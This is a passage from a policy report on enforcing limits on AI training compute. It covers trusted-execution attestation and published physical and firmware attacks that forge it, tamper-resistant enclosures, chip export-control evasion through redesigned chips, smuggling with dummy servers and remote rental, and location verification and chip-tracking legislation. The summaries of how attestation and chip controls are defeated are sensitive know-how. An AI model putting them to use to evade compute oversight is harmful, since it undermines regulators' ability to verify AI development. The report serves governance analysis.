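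Steil's list has a similar problem. It came from a talk arguing that hackers eventually break every locked system, and it covers popular devices whose owners had reasons to unlock them, with no bank cards or military equipment. The original 2007 version did include the PS3, which nobody had broken yet. Volckmann's study avoids much of this bias because it started with games that used Denuvo and then looked at what happened to them. But it covers only one kind of protection, and the general bypass came after the study ended.

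If nobody has broken a limit yet, the time it has lasted so far is only a minimum. In 2019, Chen thought that the long run of defeated consoles had ended. The Xbox One lasted more than six years after that before it was broken, so a console that would have counted as a success in 2019 now counts as a very slow failure. Activation locks and payment chips could eventually be broken too.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction. Hobbyists usually publish their discoveries for recognition, and companies that sell unlocking devices have to advertise them. An intelligence service that had broken a security processor would keep quiet so that the manufacturer didn't fix the flaw. Published survival times may therefore be fairly accurate for consoles but too long for devices that governments want to break, which would include AI chips.

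## How secure is the hardware that these limits would rest on?

Many of the proposed limits need an AI chip to give reliable evidence about itself to someone who does not trust its owner. The closest existing technology is the trusted execution environment (TEE), which cloud companies offer to customers with sensitive data. University researchers have attacked TEEs for years and published the results, so there is a good public record of how secure TEEs are, although it leaves out what intelligence services have discovered and kept secret.

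### What a trusted execution environment promises

A company that rents a server from a cloud provider normally has to trust the provider. The provider controls the hypervisor, a program that divides one server among several customers, and could use it to read their data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should make this trust unnecessary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three guarantees: the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a statement of which software it loaded.

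The signed statement, or attestation report, matters most for a ban because a regulator needs to know whether a chip is running the firmware that contains the limit. The report is reliable only if each step behind it is secure. The chip accepts only signed firmware and signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer fused into it. A separate verifier then checks the report, using the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. With Nvidia's H100, according to Ansari, the trusted execution environment (TEE) of the host computer's main processor checks the report. That processor usually comes from Intel or AMD, so a flaw in their products can make the evidence about an Nvidia chip unreliable.

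Attestation by itself blocks nothing, so the regulator would have to treat a missing report as a violation or withhold the chip's next licence.

### What Nvidia's AI chips offer

Nvidia's H100 was the first AI chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE) to be sold on a large scale. It encrypts data travelling to and from the host computer, but not data in the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor or on the fast NVLink connections between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). At first, it also protected only one chip at a time, but Nvidia has since extended protection to groups of chips.

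| Nvidia product | Chips protected together | Encrypted links between chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 | Not applicable |
| H100 and H200, later mode | 8 | No |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 (a full rack) | Yes |

Nvidia left the links unencrypted in the later H100 mode to improve performance. Nvidia says its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "now in full production", so protection across many chips has reached the market. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud companies adopting Nvidia's protected computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. Ansari's April 2026 statement that such protection did not yet extend across several chips relied on a report from the year before and is out of date.

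A large training run would still extend far beyond one protected group. The 770 H100s that could reach the MIRI draft's limit in a month would need 97 eight-chip servers. A regulator would have to combine the reports from all of them and make sure none was missing.

The protection also slows training down. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared the same eight B200s with protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, while training lost 10–13%, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed, and they did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% with high-level support.

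### Flaws that an update can fix

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a small area inside a program, have the longest record. In 2018, KU Leuven and a second team, with members from the Technion, Michigan and Adelaide, revealed Foreshadow, an attack that exposed protected data and the keys that sign attestation reports. In 2019, researchers at Birmingham, KU Leuven and Graz revealed Plundervolt, which caused errors in protected calculations by changing the processor's voltage from software. In 2020, a team from Michigan and Adelaide used SGAxe to recover attestation keys from machines that Intel considered up to date. Intel responded to all three attacks by updating its processors' low-level code. Ansari treats this history as a warning that such protection is hard to make robust in practice.

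Newer designs have also had security flaws. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, meaning a customer's entire share of a server, which makes them more suitable than SGX for AI training. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a software attack on SEV-SNP in 2023 and two attacks on TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google revealed that AMD had used an insecure method to check the signatures on its processors' low-level code, so an attacker could load a malicious version. AMD fixed the flaw, which was in the step that is supposed to ensure that only approved firmware runs.

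Two more attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November 2026. A team at ETH Zurich found Mior, which interferes with the protection as it starts up. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could read and change a protected machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. It could also make a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. Some of the same researchers had already found two other ways to attack the start-up process. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found the second attack, Skyfall, which can expose data such as an encryption key. AMD has prepared fixes for both and planned to send the last of the server firmware to manufacturers in December.

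Security fixes help cloud customers because both the customer and the provider want them installed, but a developer trying to evade a ban would prefer to keep the flaw. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a key from Gemini Lake, an older family of low-cost Intel processors. The key decrypts the individual SGX keys of those processors. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines without the latest fixes, and that the work built on flaws it had addressed as far back as 2017. It advised manufacturers and customers to install the fixes and said it would update its attestation service for the affected processors. However, someone trying to defeat a limit would choose a machine without the fixes. A regulator could reject reports from machines with outdated firmware, but only if the attacker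 could not forge those reports as well.

Attestation can also fail when the hardware works as intended. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection shows which software is running, but not which machine the connection leads to. An attacker could show the client a genuine server and divert the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The standards group responsible is now using formal verification, a mathematical check of a design. The same weakness could lead a regulator to check a compliant machine while the forbidden work ran on another.

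### Physical attacks on server memory

The attacks that matter most for a ban need physical access to the server. Since 2025, several teams have defeated the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in servers by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. These products encrypt memory, but the encryption does not fully stop someone with access to the wiring from inferring information from the encrypted data or tampering with it.

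Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Both attacks could expose SGX attestation keys on servers with an older type of memory, and Battering RAM could also change protected data. Intel (2025) responded that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against physical attackers, and declined to enter the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. But it recommended a stronger protection mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also refused to mitigate a physical attack that a team led from KU Leuven had reported.

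Later that October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue group extended its work to current server memory. The new attack, TEE.fail, used about $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. It also undermined Nvidia's protection. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI work outside any TEE while the attestation still appeared valid. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position on physical attacks had not changed, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

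In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an attack that works on current servers with Intel's TDX or SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor in these servers can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the data is the latest version. Designers left out that guarantee so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers. The team used this gap to take control of protected machines on TDX and forge their attestation reports. The device used in the attack costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The team told Intel and AMD before publishing.

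A key stolen from one server can undermine trust in reports from others. Each server has its own attestation key, so a theft exposes only that server's identity. But Keysight (2025) points out that whoever checks a report cannot know whether a stolen key produced it, and may therefore have to doubt every report of that kind. A register of chips would reduce the problem, because the regulator could expect one report from each known server and notice if the same key appeared in two places. A developer would then have to compromise every server it used. The parts for 97 DDRop devices, one for each of 97 servers, would cost less than $20,000, compared with about $24 million for the chips.

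These attacks target the memory of the host computer's main processor, so they threaten limits that rely on reports from the host, including software that records a training run from inside a TEE. They would not by themselves reset a licence meter whose secrets never leave the AI chip. Reports from the host are also the easiest kind of evidence to introduce, because the hardware is already on sale.

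### Why "out of scope" matters

Intel and AMD say openly that their products do not fully protect against physical attack. The companies designed these products mainly for a customer who fears the provider's software or a dishonest administrator, and who can rely on locked doors, cameras and contracts to keep strangers away from the server. For that customer, leaving out the more expensive physical protection is sensible. AMD's design does assume that an attacker may control the server's start-up software, which is why Mior counts as a flaw to fix and TEE.fail does not.

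Under a ban, the attacker may be the owner of the data centre. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) argue in *DDRop* that physical access is a realistic threat even in the cloud, because a technician could misuse it, someone could tamper with the equipment in transit, or a government could demand access. The owner of a private data centre already has physical access. The owner also controls the hypervisor and the start-up software, can work for months without interruption, and decides who else may enter the building.

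Intel recommends that anyone relying on a report from a server find out how well that server is physically protected, and notes that data-centre owners can prove which machines are theirs. This works if the owner is a trusted cloud company, but a regulator who suspects the owner learns only whom to inspect. Nvidia's chips have the same limitation. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

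### Firms, well-resourced groups and states

How much protection a limit needs depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari divides potential attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | What it could realistically do | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Firms avoiding costs or reports | Change poorly protected firmware, disguise forbidden work, exploit mistakes in how a chip checks licences | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
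| Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Also attack selected chips physically, for example by inferring a key from power use or disturbing the voltage during a check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States | Also take chips apart and alter their circuits, or plant a hidden weakness during design or manufacture | Make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks that current techniques, such as signed firmware, could in principle stop most firms. DDRop makes this look optimistic for limits that depend on a server's trusted execution environment (TEE). Ansari assigns physical attacks to the second tier, but a firm with hundreds of AI chips can afford a $200 device and an engineer to install it. The cost and difficulty would not deter such a firm, though the legal risk might.

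Ansari is somewhat reassured about states because altering or probing thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a very capable government. That argument works better for a rule on the largest training runs than for the MIRI draft, whose limit fewer than 800 chips could reach. It also fails if work on one chip reveals something that unlocks the rest. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger from states, because a weakness planted at a factory would appear in every chip from that production run. Inspectors might find no sign of tampering, because nobody would have altered the chips after they were made.

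### Cryptography that ages

A chip becomes less secure with time even if nobody tampers with it. A digital signature protects a licence only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one, and both computers and mathematical methods improve. Unlike software, a circuit built for one signature scheme cannot switch to a stronger one. Ansari notes that the owner therefore has to replace the hardware if experts abandon the scheme. Once anyone could forge the regulator's signature, every old chip of that design would accept forged licences, so under a ban its owner would have a strong reason to keep it.

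RSA, a widely used signature and encryption scheme, shows how this happens. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Keys of 1,024 bits were once standard, but experts have long advised against them. In February 2020, researchers using ordinary computers factored RSA-250, a test number of 829 bits, which left 1,024-bit keys with little margin. Keys are now generally 2,048 bits or more, which ordinary computers cannot break. A chip that could only use 1,024-bit keys would not have that protection.

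Large quantum computers, if engineers manage to build them, would be a bigger threat because they could break both RSA and the type of signature that Petrie chose for the embedded off-switches, whose public keys are fixed in the circuitry. Petrie and Aarne therefore want their guarantee processor to use signatures that would withstand a quantum computer, and Intel plans to add such cryptography to TDX. Designers could also let an approved update replace the signature scheme, but then anyone who stole the key for approving updates could replace it too.

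Manufacturers also retire the services that check a chip's reports. In April 2025, Intel shut down one of its two attestation systems for SGX, partly because many of the processors that used it were no longer supported. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its server processors after the next generation, though it will support existing machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. These are normal commercial decisions, but a ban would need someone to keep the checking service running for as long as the old chips could still train a forbidden model, which may be much longer than a manufacturer's usual support period.

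### How designers hope to do better

Designers of new limits know about these problems and do not propose to rely on today's TEEs forever. Their main defense against physical attack is an enclosure that responds to tampering. In the versions Petrie and Aarne describe, a fine conductive mesh surrounds the electronics, and sensors detect changes in its electrical properties. Other sensors monitor for unusual temperatures, light, radiation or voltage. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the chip. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and, where the aim is to prevent forbidden work, destroys itself. It might destroy itself by applying a damaging voltage to vital components or by permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses that the chip needs to function.

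Destroying a chip's keys when someone breaks its enclosure may not be enough to keep the chip disabled. If the chip needs a key to decrypt its firmware, losing the key would make it useless only until someone obtained a readable copy of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy, which would work on every chip.

AI chips are also hard to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure needs a path for air or liquid that does not also let in an attacker's tools. A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack would be quicker to design, because engineers would not have to fit it to each type of chip. But chips fail regularly, and nobody could open the enclosure to replace one without triggering the alarm. An attacker who got through the enclosure would also gain access to many chips at once. And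 false alarms would have to be extremely rare if each one destroyed expensive hardware.

Open designs address a different fear, that the manufacturer or its government has hidden a back door in the chip. The makers of today's best enclosures publish little about how they work, and rival states would find that secrecy hard to accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor, which would be much simpler than the AI chip it monitors, could use a published design. Each country could study the design, pick finished processors at random and scan them to check that they matched it. Three processors from different manufacturers could also check one another and decide by majority.

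Formal verification could remove some of the software mistakes found in SGX and its successors. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does so in every case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. According to Petrie and Aarne, some security code on Nvidia's chips already appears to have such proofs. The method works best on small programs, which is another reason to keep the guarantee processor simple. But a proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, so it would not have helped the Clipper chip if its engineers had specified the same 16-bit checksum. A proof also cannot stop someone from physically disturbing the circuit that runs the program.

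None of this has yet produced hardware that could resist a state. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open problem. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the four security modules with the highest US rating, although researchers did break an older IBM model. They think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but cannot say how much this would cost per device. That cost is the crucial unknown for a ban, because a developer would gain little from breaking only a handful of chips.

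Petrie and others concede that early versions of flexHEG may have to compromise on security, and they expect it to take several years to reach a high standard of physical protection. In the meantime, Petrie and Aarne think TEEs may be good enough for regulating companies within one country, where a major effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. Between rival states, they would use TEEs only as a stopgap, preferably with other sensors to corroborate the TEEs' reports and intelligence agencies looking for signs of evasion.

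## How have controls on who may have advanced chips been evaded?

Buyers have mostly got around export controls without modifying the chips, whereas people who defeated the limits in games consoles and graphics cards had to tamper with a device or its software. Some buyers bought models designed by the manufacturer to stay just within the rules, some obtained forbidden models through intermediaries, and others rented computing time in data centres abroad. A ban on AI training would need similar rules about who may hold chips and where. American legislators now want to back up the existing rules by building a location check into each chip.

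### Computers and encryption in the 1990s

US officials had trouble limiting hardware exports long before AI chips. In the 1990s they rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a ceiling that depended on the destination and the buyer. From 1996, the ceiling for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary business computers kept reaching this ceiling, so the government raised it repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. Buyers could also get around the ceiling by connecting several permitted computers into a more powerful one.

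The government could keep raising the ceiling because it mainly wanted to preserve a lead over other countries. A compute threshold in a ban is meant to keep everyone below a level considered dangerous, so raising it to match the market would defeat its purpose.

Encryption was harder still to control. The US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad electronically needed a licence, but the rules treated printed books differently. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a program for encrypting email, as a book. Two years later, supporters took a newer version out of the country in printed volumes, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000. AI chips can't be copied this way, so anyone evading today's controls has to move the chips themselves, find a legal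 substitute or use the chips remotely.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rule

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. As CNAS notes, exporters and officials could not reliably tell who held a chip after it left the country, so the department controlled whole classes of chips regardless of buyer or purpose. It had to define those classes by measurable characteristics. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both exceeded a certain arithmetic performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more.

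Nvidia's A100 exchanged data with other chips at exactly 600 GB a second. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB a second. It later made the H800 by cutting the speed of the H100's links from 900 GB a second to 400. Nvidia could sell both new chips in China without a licence.

The H800 was in effect an AI chip with a built-in limit on connection speed, though a far milder one than the proposed cap of 1 GB a second on traffic between pods. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips in less than two months, using software written to keep them computing while data moved over the slower links. The slower links did not prevent a training run well above the MIRI draft's limit.

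In October 2023, the department dropped the condition on link speed and relied on arithmetic performance, including performance relative to a chip's area. This brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement a year after the first rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance but more and faster memory. The H20 was weak for training but good for inference, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed.

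Nvidia acted legally in building the best product the rule allowed, as any manufacturer would. The MIRI draft would be harder to design around because it counts the combined computing capacity and memory of a cluster, so slower links would not bring a cluster below the limit.

The government has also both tightened and loosened the controls. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In January 2026, a new rule put the more powerful H200 under more permissive licensing, according to Lawfare.

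### How many chips have smugglers moved?

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (May 2025) put the number of AI chips that evaded the controls at tens of thousands a year. A later estimate is much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up chips of different power. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

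The top of that range is more than five times the bottom because most successful smuggling leaves no public trace. The bottom is better supported because Epoch AI found evidence, in indictments and investigative reporting, of diverted or missing chips amounting to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

For its report *Covert Compute* (September 2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of these chips for $1.7 million. The chips came through companies without the usual credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam,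 India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

These totals are much smaller than Epoch AI's, but the two do not conflict. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. Its largest number, $4.6 billion, is the value of everything the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025, whether or not the equipment went to China.

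The biggest criminal case concerns servers made by the Californian company Super Micro. On 19 March 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). An updated indictment on 8 December added a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of diverting more than $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, The Straits Times reports in *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

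AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly used an intermediary company to hide the real customers and set out dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left for China. Liaw also allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry their review of suspicious orders. If the allegations are true, nobody had to break a chip's security, because the inspectors checked that equipment was present but had no way to confirm that it was the right equipment.

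Most of these allegations have not yet been tested at trial. One defendant pleaded guilty in October, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", or Megaspeed, which describes its business as lawful.

| Source | What it counts | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, full estimate | All chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Has to estimate undetected smuggling |
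| Epoch AI, documented cases | Diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Includes unproven allegations |
| C4ADS, purchases | Restricted chips in Chinese institutions' contracts over about six months | At least 56 chips, $1.7 million | Only chips named in the records |
| C4ADS, shipments | Exports through three countries, 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Only shipments visible in trade data |
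| Super Micro indictment | Servers in one alleged scheme | More than $2.5 billion | Trial still to come |

Even the lowest overall estimate is far too high for a ban. If better enforcement had stopped 99% of the 290,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 2,900 would still have got through, nearly four times the 770 or so that could complete in a month a training run the MIRI draft forbids. They would probably have gone to many different buyers, making it less likely that any one buyer had enough for such a run, but single orders can be large. According to the indictment, Liaw urged his Chinese contact in July 2025 to order 256 servers. At eight chips each, a common configuration, that would be 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

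Controls can also be evaded when chips are ordered from the factory. CSIS describes an allegation that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips made by TSMC. Inspectors who counted chips at the factory, as the MIRI draft proposes, would have seen these being made, but they would also have needed to find out who had really ordered them.

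### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one. Export rules traditionally apply when a chip moves to a new country or owner. A Chinese developer renting time on chips in Malaysia receives only the results, over the internet, so renting the chips doesn't require moving them across a border.

The US government moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule treats a subsidiary as based where its ultimate parent company is based. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already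 had them must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to five countries where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report on their chips. The bureau also tightened the conditions under which factories may make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, the route Huawei allegedly used.

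The rental rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a front company that deceived a server manufacturer could try to deceive a cloud provider too. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. These systems are also neural networks that run on AI chips, so somebody has to check whether a customer is really training one.

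Renting chips would be a smaller problem under a worldwide ban, since the same training runs would be forbidden everywhere. Cloud providers could apply the threshold to every customer without checking who owned the company. Renting could again be used to evade the ban if a country with large data centres stayed outside the agreement.

### Evidence that the controls still work

Smuggling on this scale has not given China equal access to computing power. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips have to use weaker ones. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still lags behind Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

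National production figures show a wider gap. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. These figures leave out smuggled, rented and legally imported chips, so they overstate the difference in what developers on each side can use. Much of the gap also comes from separate controls on chipmaking machines, which are larger, rarer and much harder to smuggle than chips.

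The smuggling figures support the view that the controls matter. If Epoch AI's median is right, about two-thirds of China's AI computing capacity came from legal purchases and domestic production, and buyers went to great trouble and expense to get the remaining third from smuggled chips, which few would have done if good substitutes had been easy to find.

Export controls succeed if they keep a rival well behind, and the evidence suggests that they have had a real effect despite the leaks. A ban is harder to enforce, because a country can be far behind in total computing power and still have many times what a forbidden training run requires. The same evidence therefore counts against relying on such controls to enforce a low compute threshold.

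### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification means checking where a chip is, usually from how long it takes to answer a signal from a known server. As in remote attestation, the chip signs a fresh random number from the server, but here the server also times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

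The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300,000 km in a second, or 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. It is usually much closer, since light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China, because even the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. Near a border, the server has to be closer and the reply faster. A reply must arrive within one millisecond to prove that a chip is within 150 km. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows the area to where the circles overlap.

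IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that this method is hard to fake because an owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A chip can therefore appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. A late reply does not show that the chip is in China, since a busy network could have caused the delay, so the regulator has to ask for proof that the chip is inside a permitted area and treat a late reply as a failure to prove it.

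The chip must sign its reply as well as return it quickly, because otherwise any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai. Engineers can add a security circuit that signs the reply and returns it as quickly as possible, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The check is only as secure as the chip's private key, and researchers have extracted comparable keys from server processors.

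### What would location checks cost, and what would they catch?

IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, estimated that a location-checking scheme using only software would probably cost less than $1 million, about the price of 32 H100s, to set up and maintain for several years. CNAS (2025) also recommended that chip designers add such software, so that an owner could prove a chip was not in China, and that exporters notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. A location check is much less useful without a record of where the chip should be.

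The most thorough assessment is more guarded. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged tracking methods by how accurate and secure they were and whether regulators could verify the result and repeat the check. Timed signals and physical inspections did best. Timed signals were more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to post chips in for examination. They also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grew.

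CSET concluded that a system could be built at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. But CSET also found significant shortcomings that limit the system's effectiveness and overall value, and thought these had received too little attention. It recommended letting companies try different methods first. After a test period, the Bureau of Industry and Security could choose one or keep the choice open.

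CSET also wanted one body to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party to run the servers. Otherwise, a company that profits from selling chips might be responsible for reporting its own customers for smuggling them.

The results are best treated as leads, because a chip that stops responding may be broken, in storage, switched off or in China. If 1% of a million chips were out of contact for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 cases to check. They could start with large groups of chips that stopped responding together. The checks would at least be harder to pass with dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key to sign a reply.

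Location checks would not catch a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they are allowed to be. They would also miss chips that reached China before the checks began, unless the owners installed the new software. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands of such chips are already there.

Timed signals are also too imprecise to enforce a ban on their own. Locating a chip to within 1,500 km leaves a search area of about 7 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia. A regulator enforcing the MIRI draft would need to know whether 770 chips were working together in one undeclared building or sitting in 49 separate clusters of no more than 16. Timed signals could usefully show that a chip had left the region of its declared data centre, but inspectors would have to find out where it was and how many others it was clustered with.

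### Where does the Chip Security Act stand?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. According to CSIS, the original version would have required location verification within 180 days and then an assessment of whether further security features were feasible. The White House seemed open to the idea. In its AI Action Plan that summer, it told the Commerce Department to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features". Cotton (2025) quoted that line in a letter urging the department to test such features in Malaysia.

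The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. Some reports mistook this vote, which only sent the bill to the full House, for final approval. Kozlowskyj's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), for example, said that Congress had approved the act that day.

The committee's version was also weaker than descriptions of it as a tracking law suggest. It gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and only as far as practicable with techniques that were feasible when the act became law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options included timed signals and periodic inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that inspections should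 be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged dummy servers support the objection.

In August, the White House still opposed the act and two other chip bills, Semafor reported. Their supporters wanted to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The bills' prospects improved in early December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's dealings with Megaspeed. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), all three bills are in the House's final version of the defence bill.

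That version, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, bans exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and instructs the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. On 9 December, the Chip Security Act was still not law. The House was due to vote on the defence bill within days, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress can still drop chip measures late in the process. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got another one, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

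### The dispute over tracking

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the remark.

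Foster has a stake in the issue and is recounting an informal conversation, so this is weak evidence by itself. But it fits what IAPS and CSET found independently, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites demonstrations of timed checks on H100s. The method almost certainly works on a chip whose owner cooperates. The association's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible", because nobody has run such a system across millions of chips while smugglers tried to defeat it.

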